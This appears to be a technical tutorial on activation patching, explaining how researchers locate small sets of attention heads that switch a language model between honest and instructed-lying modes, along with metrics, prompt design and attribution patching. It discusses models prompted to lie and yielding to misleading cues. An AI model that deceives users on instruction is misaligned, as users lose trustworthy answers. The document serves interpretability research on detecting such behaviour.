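# Finding a Small Set of Attention Heads That Switches a Language Model's Behaviour by Activation Patching

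## Attention heads and what it means to patch one

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause an output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of its intermediate values (its activations), and writes them into a second run on a different input. If the second run then produces the same output as the first, that output depends on something in the copied values. In language models, these values often come from attention heads, small units that number in the hundreds or thousands per model.

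In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Meta's model LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false. With an ordinary system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation), the model nearly always got easy scientific facts right. When instructed to lie, it called true statements false and false statements true. The researchers then copied the outputs of 46 attention heads, 0.9% of the total, from the honest run into the lying run. The instruction to lie was still in the prompt and the model's weights were unchanged, but the model went back to calling most true statements true.

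### From tokens to logits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, a layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector at every position, the residual stream. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, write the work of one layer as a sum. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ before the layer and $x_i'$ for the same vector after it, the sum is:

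$$x_i' = x_i + m_i + \sum_{h} W_O^{h} z_i^{h}$$

Here $z_i^{h}$ is the vector that head $h$ computes at position $i$, $W_O^{h}$ is a matrix that maps it to the size of the residual stream, and $m_i$ is the output of the MLP. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself, and whatever a head adds to it stays there unless a later part of the model cancels it.

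After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum) converts them to probabilities. In the lying experiment only two logits matter, and the convenient number is their difference:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{True}) - \text{logit}(\text{False}) = \log \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{False})}$$

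A positive logit difference means that the model prefers "True".

### Inside one head

A head compares the current position with every position up to and including it, and takes a weighted average of what it finds there. It uses three matrices to make a query, a key and a value from the residual stream:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The match between query and key sets the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 over the positions $j \le i$:

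$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The head output $z$ is the weighted sum of the values, and the output projection $W_O$ adds the result to the residual stream:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O z_i$$

In LLaMA-2-70b-chat the residual stream has 8,192 numbers per position, and each of the 64 heads in a layer has a $z$ of 128.

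Substituting the definitions shows that the four matrices work in pairs. The attention weights depend on $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The head writes $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, so $W_V$ and $W_O$ matter only through $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call the first product the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, and the second the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from the positions it reads.

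Copying $z$ combines the effects of a head's attention weights and the values it reads. Suppose a head with a two-number $z$ attends to two earlier tokens. In one run its weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the tokens' values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so $z$ = (0.8, 0.2). In another run $z$ = (0.2, 0.8). The head may have swapped its weights, or it may have kept them while the two tokens swapped their values. We can't tell which from $z$ alone, but we can by patching only the attention pattern. Sun and colleagues did this for heads that decide multiple-choice answers, and concluded that a misleading passage in the prompt acts mainly by changing which tokens those heads attend to. The heads then copy whichever option they attend to.

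### The patch itself

The source prompt supplies the activations, and the target prompt is the one whose run receives them. The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store $z$ for the chosen head at the chosen token positions.
2. Run the model on the target prompt, but when the computation reaches that head, replace its $z$ with the stored one. Let everything after it run as usual.
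3. Read the answer, either as the token the model now prefers or as the change in the logit difference.

In the second step the residual stream at the patched position changes by exactly

$$W_O \left( z_i^{\text{source}} - z_i^{\text{target}} \right)$$

and all further effects come from later layers responding to that change. If a head computes the same $z$ in both runs, patching it does nothing. This is what makes the method selective. A head that tracks the fact that the text is English will give nearly the same output under an honest and a lying prompt, and it drops out of the results however much the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the point with "The Colosseum is in". With "The Louvre is in" as the source, a patch finds the parts that handle the landmark. With an Italian version of the same sentence as the source,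 it finds the parts that handle the language.

Researchers can also patch keys, values or a head's output after the projection. But in many models, including LLaMA-2-70b-chat, groups of heads share keys and values, so changing one shared key would affect several heads at once. Each head has its own $z$, which is why *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches only $z$.

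"Source" and "target" name only the direction of copying, and either behaviour can be the source. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) reversed the direction of the opening example by averaging activations from lying runs of the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and writing them into honest runs. Patching a handful of middle-layer heads produced most of the change in the answer, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Researchers often call the two runs "clean" and "corrupted", which suits a damaged prompt but fits badly when both prompts work as intended. The method also has several names, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) list in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

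### Where the method came from

Causal mediation analysis is the oldest of these, and it comes from statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has an effect of its own. Aspirin is then a mediator, and the analysis separates the effect that runs through it from the rest. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated the parts of a language model as mediators. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 put 3.1% on "he" and 22.4% on "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of such a change runs through one component, they kept "nurse" in the text and set that component to the value it takes when the text has "man". This quantity is the indirect effect, and computing it is activation patching:

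$$\text{IE} = m(\text{target run with } z \leftarrow z^{\text{source}}) - m(\text{target run})$$

where $m$ is any measure of the output. (Vig and colleagues divided the difference by the unpatched value.) For attention heads they used sentences with ambiguous pronouns and replaced the attention weights, not $z$. Ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

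Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the idea into a method called causal tracing. They ran a larger GPT-2 on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", ran it again with random noise added to the subject's embedding so that it no longer gave the right answer, and then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single middle-layer state at the subject's last token raised it by 8.7 points.

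In the same year, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained a whole behaviour in terms of individual heads. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and worked backwards from the logits to find a circuit of 26 heads. For the second run they used ordinary sentences with other names instead of noise. Later searches for heads that switch a behaviour draw more on this study than on causal tracing, since they also compare two intelligible prompts and report a list of heads.

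### Why heads, and what a head patch leaves out

Researchers can also patch other parts of a model, from whole layers down to single neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, and heads fall in the middle of the range. LLaMA-2-70b-chat has 80 layers, so naming a layer gives only a rough location. It has 5,120 heads, so a set of 46 is a fairly precise location, and testing every head is still practical. Heads are also part of the architecture, whereas an arbitrary direction in activation space must first be found with a classifier or some other added tool.

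The heads in a layer work in parallel and their contributions are added together, as the first equation shows. A researcher can therefore replace one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. The heads' effects on the answer need not add up, because later layers respond non-linearly to the new total. For gender bias in the models Vig and colleagues tried, the separate effects of all heads summed to within about 11% of their joint effect, but this may not hold for other behaviours.

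The largest omission from a list of heads is the MLPs. For factual recall, they may matter more than attention. Meng and colleagues measured a peak indirect effect of 6.6 percentage points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention at the subject's last token. Wang and colleagues did not patch MLPs in their main experiments. Removing any single MLP after the first left GPT-2 small's performance on their task mostly intact, but removing all the later ones made it unable to do the task. So even when patching a few heads switches an answer, the model still relies on MLPs. How much the switch depends on them varies with the behaviour. In the persuasion experiments of Sun and colleagues, patching MLP layers had far less effect than patching the few best heads, in all four model families.

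A head patch can also be too coarse. It copies all of $z$, and a head may encode several unrelated pieces of information in those 128 numbers. For the strongest head in Llama-3, Sun and colleagues found that three directions in its output accounted for most of the effect. Patching only those three restored much of the model's ability to answer correctly, while patching everything except them had little effect.

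### Switching a mode

A behavioural mode is a way of answering that a prompt induces across many questions. Lying is one example. A lying model says "True" whenever the statement is false, so lying differs from a tendency to output "False". Yielding to a hint is another example. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines models that switch from a correct multiple-choice answer to the letter that a cue in the prompt points to, and traces this behaviour to a small set of heads in the middle and late layers.

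A set of heads is sufficient to switch a mode if copying all of them together from source to target closes more than a stated share of the gap between the two behaviours. This is a weaker property than the word "sufficient" suggests, because the rest of the model keeps running. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test, replacing the heads outside their circuit with average activations and checking whether the remaining model could still do the task. A sufficient set also need not be the smallest possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that most studies don't claim to have found the smallest.

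A head is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. Removing a head, or ablating it, means setting its output to zero or to an average. A closely related test replaces its output with the output from a run without the behaviour. A head can be sufficient without being necessary if another head can deliver the same signal. If a later step needs signals from two heads, each is necessary but not sufficient alone. The first pattern is common enough in real models to matter. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies Pythia-1B, a small model, on prompts whose example labels override the meaning of the text it should classify. Patching four heads accounts for most of the effect, and no single head is a bottleneck.

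Neither test shows what information the heads carry. In the lying experiment both runs contain the same statement, so the copied outputs might hold something like "answer truthfully" or just "True", and either would produce the same flip. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a head in a Qwen model doing clock arithmetic that passed on the general context of the prompt, even though earlier tests suggested it stored which operation to perform. In those tests, ablating five heads damaged the answers, and restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. But copying that head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while a control patch that left the requested operation unchanged raised it by 1.338.

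## Designing the prompt pair and measuring the switch

A patch transfers only what differs between the two runs, so if the lying prompt is also ruder than the honest one, the search may find heads that respond to rudeness. The choice of prompts therefore limits what any later result can mean, as does the number used to decide whether the behaviour has switched.

### One difference between the prompts

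The source and target prompts should ideally have the same question, answer options and closing tokens, and differ in one sentence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* uses a plain multiple-choice question as the source prompt and adds a cue toward a wrong option for the target prompt. To compare weak and strong cues, its researchers insert every wording at the same place, just before the answer instruction. Preprocessing had left the cued and uncued prompts identical in 24% of the rows for one type of cue, so the researchers excluded those rows from their rates.

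The prompts in the lying study are less closely matched. Campbell and colleagues used Llama 2's standard system prompt as the honest source, which also asks for safe, unbiased and positive answers, so the heads they found may partly track those requests. Their list includes a more closely matched pair: "You are to answer the following questions in a truthful manner", and the same sentence with "lying" in place of "truthful".

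Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a small difference between the two prompts when searching for components and a broad one when checking a finished hypothesis. In the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", changing only the second "John" to "Mary" isolates the components that track who receives the milk. Changing all the names brings in everything relevant to the task.

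### Which questions to keep

A wrong answer shows a lying mode only if the model could have given the right one. Campbell and colleagues kept a statement only if a smaller Llama model classified it correctly with a probability above 0.85. *Many Biases, One Circuit* instead filters with the tested model, counting a switch to the cued option only if the model answers the question correctly without the cue.

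Such a filter can distort comparisons between models. In that study, four of the six pretrained models could barely answer questions in chat format, so few questions remained on which a cue could mislead them. Later training therefore seemed to make four models more susceptible to cues in chat format. In plain text, which both the pretrained and the further-trained versions can handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

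The correct answers should also be split evenly across the labels. Suppose a model lies about every statement, and a patch only makes it always answer "True". The model is now right about every true statement and still wrong about every false one. Its accuracy rises from 0 to 50% on a balanced set, but to 90% on a set with 90% true statements, which could be mistaken for restored honesty.

Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, measured how large this effect can be. He trained soft prefixes, short sequences of vectors placed before a prompt, to make models call valid arguments invalid. One model, a Qwen3.6, already answered "invalid" on 90.6% of the items. Adding 2 to its score for "invalid", without a prefix, flipped its answer on 78.3% of the valid arguments and damaged none of the other answers. Chen therefore randomised which letter stood for which answer, to separate a preference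 for a meaning from a preference for a symbol. Reporting accuracy separately for each label, as Campbell and colleagues did, is a simpler safeguard.

### Reading the answer from one token

The logit difference must be measured at a position where the next token reveals the model's choice, but chat models often start their replies with something else. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. The first token may not be one of the options, as in "I believe the answer is A". It may also match an option by coincidence, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article. The usual remedy is to write the opening of the model's reply into both prompts, as the lying study did, so that the next token is the answer.

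One answer may still correspond to several tokens, for example "B" with and without a leading space. *Many Biases, One Circuit* combines the variants $V_L$ of a letter $L$ into one score:

$$s(L) = \log \sum_{t \in V_L} \exp(\text{logit}(t))$$

This is the right way to add them, because $\exp(s(L))$ is proportional to the total probability of the variants.

A fixed readout still needs checking against what the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) warned in *My Answer is C* against relying on first-token probabilities alone, because instruction-tuned models may open with "Sure" or refuse to answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, the letter scores matched the generated answer on 94% to 100% of prompts for chat-tuned models, but mostly on 60% to 93% for pretrained models in plain text. This mismatch changed a conclusion about one OLMo-2 model. Training made it significantly more likely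 to follow cues when measured by letter scores (p = 0.04), but the increase was not significant when measured by generated text (p = 0.21).

### Matching token positions

To patch a head at a position in the target run, a researcher has to know which source position corresponds to it. Two system prompts rarely have the same number of tokens. If everything after them is identical, the solution is to count from the end. With $n_{\text{src}}$ and $n_{\text{tgt}}$ for the lengths of the prompts, target position $j$ receives the activation from source position

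$$j + (n_{\text{src}} - n_{\text{tgt}})$$

For example, if the source has 120 tokens and the target has 90, target position 85 receives the activation from source position 115. Chen used the same rule for his prefixes. A prefix of $m$ vectors moves every prompt token $m$ places forward, so he paired token $i$ with position $i + m$ and never patched the prefix itself. The tokens of differing instructions have no counterparts, so this kind of patch must leave them unchanged.

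Counting token positions fails when the middle of the prompt varies in length. One solution is to use only pairs of equal length, as Zhang and Nanda did for 145 pairs of factual prompts. Another is to match positions by role. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) label spans of text by their role in the sentence, so "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, although they differ in length.

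Models that reason in writing before they answer add another difficulty because the two runs may produce reasoning of different lengths. Partly for this reason, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) uses a version of Qwen3-4B without written reasoning.

### How many positions to patch

*Many Biases, One Circuit* patches heads only at the last token, which tests the effect of a head's output where the answer begins. All earlier positions keep their target activations, so heads in later layers can still read from them at the last token and restore the target behaviour. Patching a window of final tokens blocks part of this route, and patching every matched position blocks most of it, but patching more positions makes it harder to tell where the head's output matters.

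Chen's results show how much the choice can matter. He copied the residual stream, not single heads, at late layers (such as layer 35 of 40 in the Qwen3.6 model) from runs without a prefix into runs with one. He then measured how much of the prefix's effect on the answer score this removed.

| Model | All prompt tokens | Answer token only | Tokens of the logic problem only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
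| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Patching only the answer token would have had almost no effect in two of these models. The full patch also covered the instruction, the answer labels and the answer cue. Chen did not patch those separately, so the table does not show which positions produce the effect. Patching the 46 heads in the lying experiment gave a similar pattern, raising accuracy to only 8.8% at the last token but to 83.0% at the last 25 tokens.

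A narrow patch also carries different information at different depths. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model read a letter from one panel of an image, and patched the residual stream at the last token from a source run into a target run. Up to layer 20, the patch almost never changed the answer. In layers 23 to 29, it carried a location, and the target run read whatever letter its own image had there. From layer 30 on, the target run nearly always gave the source's letter. A late patch at the last token may therefore switch the answer only because it copies one the source run has already computed.

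Patching all positions at once can also hide a head that helps at one position and hurts at another. Haklay and colleagues studied a related problem in GPT-2 small. They scored connections between components at each position, then added up the scores with and without letting positive and negative ones cancel. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed in 17.1% of their entries, while lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed in only 3.9%.

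### Measuring the switch

The simplest measure counts answers. Let $Q$ be the set of questions that passed the filter and $\hat{a}(q)$ the answer the model prefers on question $q$. The flip rate tells how strongly the two prompts separate the modes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_{\text{tgt}}(q) \neq \hat{a}_{\text{src}}(q)\right]$$

For a patch, the matching count is the share of these flips, the set $F$, on which the patched run returns to the source answer:

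$$\text{flips reversed} = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{q \in F} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_{\text{pt}}(q) = \hat{a}_{\text{src}}(q)\right]$$

(*Many Biases, One Circuit* calls this second quantity recovery. Here recovery means the share of the logit gap that a patch closes, defined below.)

Counts ignore everything short of a changed answer, so most searches for heads also need a continuous measure. The logit difference is the usual choice, but its labels have to follow the question: LD is $\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(b)$, where $a$ is the source answer to that question and $b$ the target answer. An honest model says "True" to some statements and "False" to others, and an average of "True" minus "False" over a balanced set would cancel most of the difference between honesty and lying. The raw effect of a patch is $\text{LD}_{\text{pt}} - \text{LD}_{\text{tgt}}$. Dividing by the whole gap gives the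 normalised recovery:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{pt}} - \text{LD}_{\text{tgt}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{src}} - \text{LD}_{\text{tgt}}}$$

Two further measures use probabilities. The probability change looks at one answer, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the output distributions over all tokens $t$:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{pt}}(a) - P_{\text{tgt}}(a), \qquad D(P_{\text{src}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{src}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{src}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

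A patch that works reduces $D$. The share of the divergence it removes is $1 - D(P_{\text{src}} \| P_{\text{pt}}) / D(P_{\text{src}} \| P_{\text{tgt}})$.

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the source run and −2 in the target run, a gap of 5. A patch that reaches +1.5 has moved it by 3.5, so $R = 3.5/5 = 0.7$, and the answer flips. A patch that reaches −0.5 has moved it by 1.5, so $R = 0.3$, and the answer stays the same. If the two answers share all the probability, the measures compare as follows:

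| Run | LD | P(a) | Recovery | Share of probability gap closed | Share of KL divergence removed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b |
| Weaker patch | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.59 | b |
| Stronger patch | +1.5 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.96 | a |
| Source | +3 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a |

The answer changes when the logit difference crosses zero, which happens here at a recovery of 0.4. In general, the threshold is $-\text{LD}_{\text{tgt}} / (\text{LD}_{\text{src}} - \text{LD}_{\text{tgt}})$, so it varies from question to question. Two patches with the same average recovery can therefore reverse very different numbers of flips.

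Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploration because components add to the residual stream, and an addition there changes the logits roughly linearly. The change in probability also depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to the logit difference raises $P(a)$ from 12% to 50% in the target run but only from 95% to 99% in the source run. Counts miss even more of a partial effect. The weaker patch in the table doesn't change the count at all, and if several heads each contribute a little, only the one that crosses the threshold changes it. A count may still suit the final check of a set, which tests whether the model gives the other answer.

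Probability also cannot fall below zero, which limits how large a negative effect it can show. Zhang and Nanda looked for heads that work against the right name in the name-completion task of GPT-2 small. In their altered prompts the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Their cut-off for reporting a negative head was −0.027. One known negative head scored −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability but detected it when they measured the logit difference.

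Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model. If a patch makes every token equally likely, the logit difference is 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.4 in the example. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the other measures reveal the damage, because $P(a)$ falls almost to zero and the KL divergence rises from 1.8 to about 10.2. It therefore helps to look at the two answers' log-probabilities separately. However, KL divergence also reflects changes in the output that are unrelated to the behaviour.

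Normalising can mislead when the denominator is small. On a question where the gap is only 0.1, a shift of 0.5 gives a recovery of 5, and a few such questions can dominate an average. Dividing the average shift by the average gap avoids this. Zhang and Nanda found a similar effect when testing GPT-J on arithmetic. A measure from an earlier study produced an extremely sharp peak across layers because it divided by the tiny probability of the right answer in the altered run.

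### Noise or a second real prompt

In the early 2020s, some researchers produced the second run by adding Gaussian noise, as in causal tracing, and others by replacing words, as in the name-completion study. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in 2023 and found that they could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

One of their tests was the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. They altered the "45" by adding noise or replacing it with "01", then restored one head at a time across 300 prompts. The two methods picked mostly different heads. By logit difference, replacement found five heads and noise found eight, with three in common. Only two heads, 7.10 and 9.1 (layer, then head), appeared under both methods with every measure. Four of the five heads found by replacement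 matched earlier studies of the task, but the results with noise did not fit those studies well.

Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise disturbs mechanisms besides the one under study because it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. In the name-completion task, the heads that copy the right name normally put 0.58 of their attention on it. Under noise they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring an earlier group of heads that guide this attention fully repaired the answer after replacement, but only about half repaired it after noise. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative.

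Later work mostly used real prompts. In 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that noise "has not been used much recently". In 2025 Haklay and colleagues used the "01" replacement for the same task. There was never much reason to use noise for behavioural modes, because a noisy prompt does not put the model into another mode.

In the same comparison, the list of heads also depended on which token the researchers replaced. When they altered the second mention of the repeated name, they missed at least two of the three heads that copy the answer. When they altered the first mention and the other name instead, most combinations of method and measure found all three, but none found the heads that guide the attention of those three. A list of heads from one pair of honest and lying prompts may be incomplete in the same way, so there is good reason to repeat the search with other wordings.

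### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between copying activations from a working run into a broken one, which tests for sufficiency, and copying them the other way, which tests for necessity. When the model has two modes, such as honesty and lying, the label depends on which behaviour is being studied. Copying honest activations into a lying run tests whether they are sufficient for honesty and whether the lying activations they replace were necessary for lying.

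The two patching directions can give opposite results because heads interact. Suppose a model lies only when heads A and B both signal "lie". Patching either head's activation from the honest run into the lying run stops the lying, but patching just one from the lying run into the honest run does nothing. If a signal from either head is enough to make the model lie, only the patch into the honest run changes its behaviour. A search that patches one head at a time in one direction will miss both heads in one of these cases.

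A patch can also succeed without including every head that matters. A late head's output in the source run already depends on the earlier heads it read from, so copying that output can restore the behaviour even while the earlier heads stay in the target mode.

Campbell and colleagues patched the same 46 heads in both directions, and the results depended on the lying prompt. On scientific facts, accuracy was 96.2% in the honest run and 4.4% in the lying run with the prompt used to select the heads. Patching honest activations into the lying run raised its accuracy to 83.0%, and patching lying activations into the honest run lowered its accuracy to 19.5%. Each patch closed about 85% of the accuracy gap between the two runs. With a shorter prompt that asked for answers "in a deceptive manner", honest activations still stopped most of the lying, raising accuracy from 8.2% to 88.7% (91% of the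 gap), but lying activations lowered the honest run's accuracy only to 71.1% (29% of the gap).

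## Scoring every attention head

The 46 heads in the lying study came out of a leave-one-out search over a larger group of candidates. Any search of this kind needs a number for each head. Let $C$ be the set of candidate heads and $R(S)$ the recovery from patching every head in a set $S$ at once. Two scores follow directly:

$$s_{\text{single}}(h) = R(\{h\}), \qquad s_{\text{loo}}(h) = R(C) - R(C \setminus \{h\})$$

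The single-head score is the recovery from patching head $h$ alone. The leave-one-out score is the recovery lost when the patch covers every candidate except $h$. The two scores often differ, though they would be equal if the effects of heads were additive.

### AND pairs and OR pairs

The interactions that make the two patching directions disagree also separate these two scores. Suppose heads A and B account for the whole switch. In an AND pair both must carry their source activations, in an OR pair either one is enough, and in an additive pair each closes half the gap. A and B then get the same scores as each other:

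| How A and B combine | Recovery, one patched | Recovery, both patched | Single-head score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ranking heads by the effect of patching each one alone puts the AND pair at the bottom, among heads that have no effect, because both heads must be patched to change the behaviour. A leave-one-out ranking does the same to the OR pair, because either head is enough without the other. Counting flips can also make heads with additive effects look like an AND pair, if only their combined effect crosses the threshold for a flip.

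Heimersheim and Nanda point out that OR pairs can also arise between heads that aren't duplicates, when a later head depends on an earlier one. If head B uses head A's output, patching either one can switch the answer. Leaving one of them out of a joint patch then doesn't change the result, even though the behaviour depends on both.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement to sort connections between components. They search once by copying activations from the working run into the altered one, and once in the opposite direction. Connections found only in the first search belong to OR gates, those found only in the second belong to AND gates, and those found in both are additive. The two searches need matching cut-offs, or additive connections are misclassified. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths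 for the same function, while AND gates often joined different functions that the task needed together. The two head scores can be compared in a similar way, so a head that ranks high on either one is worth including among the candidates.

### What a full sweep costs

Each score takes one patched run per head per question. Scoring all 5,120 heads of LLaMA-2-70b-chat on 50 questions therefore takes 256,000 runs, and computing both scores doubles that. Restricting the sweep to five layers of 64 heads, or 320 heads, reduces the count to 16,000 runs per score. Scoring each token position separately multiplies these counts by the number of positions.

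Scoring only the heads in selected layers takes fewer runs, but it works only if those are the right layers. Patching all the heads of one layer at a time and keeping the layers with the largest effects takes only 4,000 runs for 80 layers, but it can select the wrong ones. If the switch requires patching one head in layer 20 and another in layer 40, patching either layer alone has no effect. A layer can also score near zero because one of its heads moves the output toward the source answer and another moves it away. Late layers may score high only because they copy an answer that earlier layers have already computed.

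*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* describes a task where searching only a narrow window of layers would mislead. Gemma-2-2B completes three-token patterns, such as ABA, after seeing examples of them. The leading heads for the three stages of this task sit in layers 6 and 8, layer 14 and layer 18, so no five adjacent layers contain them all. Copying the head outputs for all three stages from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 17% to 88%. Copying only those for the last stage still raised it to 67%. A search confined to the layers around 18 could therefore find a strong effect and miss the earlier heads.

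### Estimating every patch from one gradient

A much cheaper way to cover the whole model is attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a linear approximation to activation patching. Let $m(z)$ be the logit difference in the target run, as a function of one head's output $z$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the target value gives

$$m(z^{\text{src}}) \approx m(z^{\text{tgt}}) + (z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{tgt}})^\top \nabla_z m(z^{\text{tgt}})$$

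Moving $m(z^{\text{tgt}})$ to the left leaves the effect of the patch on that side and an activation difference times a gradient on the other. Summed over the patched positions $i$, the estimated effect of head $h$ is

$$\hat{s}(h) = \sum_i \left(z_{h,i}^{\text{src}} - z_{h,i}^{\text{tgt}}\right)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_{h,i}}\bigg|_{\text{tgt}}$$

For the two-number head from earlier, $z$ is (0.8, 0.2) in the source run and (0.2, 0.8) in the target run. If the gradient is (2, −1), the estimate is 0.6 × 2 + (−0.6) × (−1) = 1.8. If the gap between the two runs is 5, the estimated recovery is 1.8 / 5 = 0.36. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses this sum to rank heads by the effect of replacing their activations in a deceptive continuation with those from an honest one.

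The method gets the estimate for every head from three passes, one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass on the target. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so 50 questions take the equivalent of about 200 forward passes instead of 256,000. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speed-up for patching every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

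A straight-line estimate is accurate when the change is small. One head contributes a small part of the residual stream, so swapping its output changes the stream little. The output projection that maps $z$ into the stream is also linear. Replacing the whole residual stream at a position is a much larger change, and Nanda found that the estimate was bad in that case.

The estimate misses the same heads as the score it approximates. In an AND pair, a small change to A alone has no effect while B is still in its target state, so the gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that linear estimates computed in this direction miss every member of an AND gate. One could instead estimate the leave-one-out score by taking the gradient from the run with every candidate patched and multiplying it by the difference between the head's stored output and the output it would compute in that run, but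 this estimate misses OR pairs.

### Where the gradient misleads, and the corrections

In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for heads and neurons with large true effects but small estimated ones, and traced these underestimates to two causes. One is saturated attention. When only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is an S-shaped function of its attention score, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the weight is 0.998 and patching the key lowers the score by 8, reducing the weight to 0.12. The slope at the starting point is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.02, while the true drop is 0.88.

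The other cause is cancellation between a head's direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through later layers, which can have opposite signs. If the two effects are +2.0 and −1.8, the true total is 0.2. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.02, so the head appears to have almost no effect.

Their improved method, AtP\*, has a correction for each cause. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only to the rest of the model. This leaves the estimate for $z$ unchanged, so it matters only to a study that also patches queries or keys. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. With $\hat{s}_\ell(h)$ for the estimate when layer $\ell$ is blocked and $L$ for the number of layers, the score on one prompt pair is

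$$\hat{c}(h) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{s}_\ell(h)\right|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the head's own layer removes its estimate. If a direct and an indirect effect cancel, blocking a layer on the indirect route exposes the direct one. Blocking each layer in turn takes $L$ extra backward passes per question, which is 80 for LLaMA-2-70b-chat. The absolute values discard the sign, so the score doesn't separate heads that push toward the source answer from heads that push against it.

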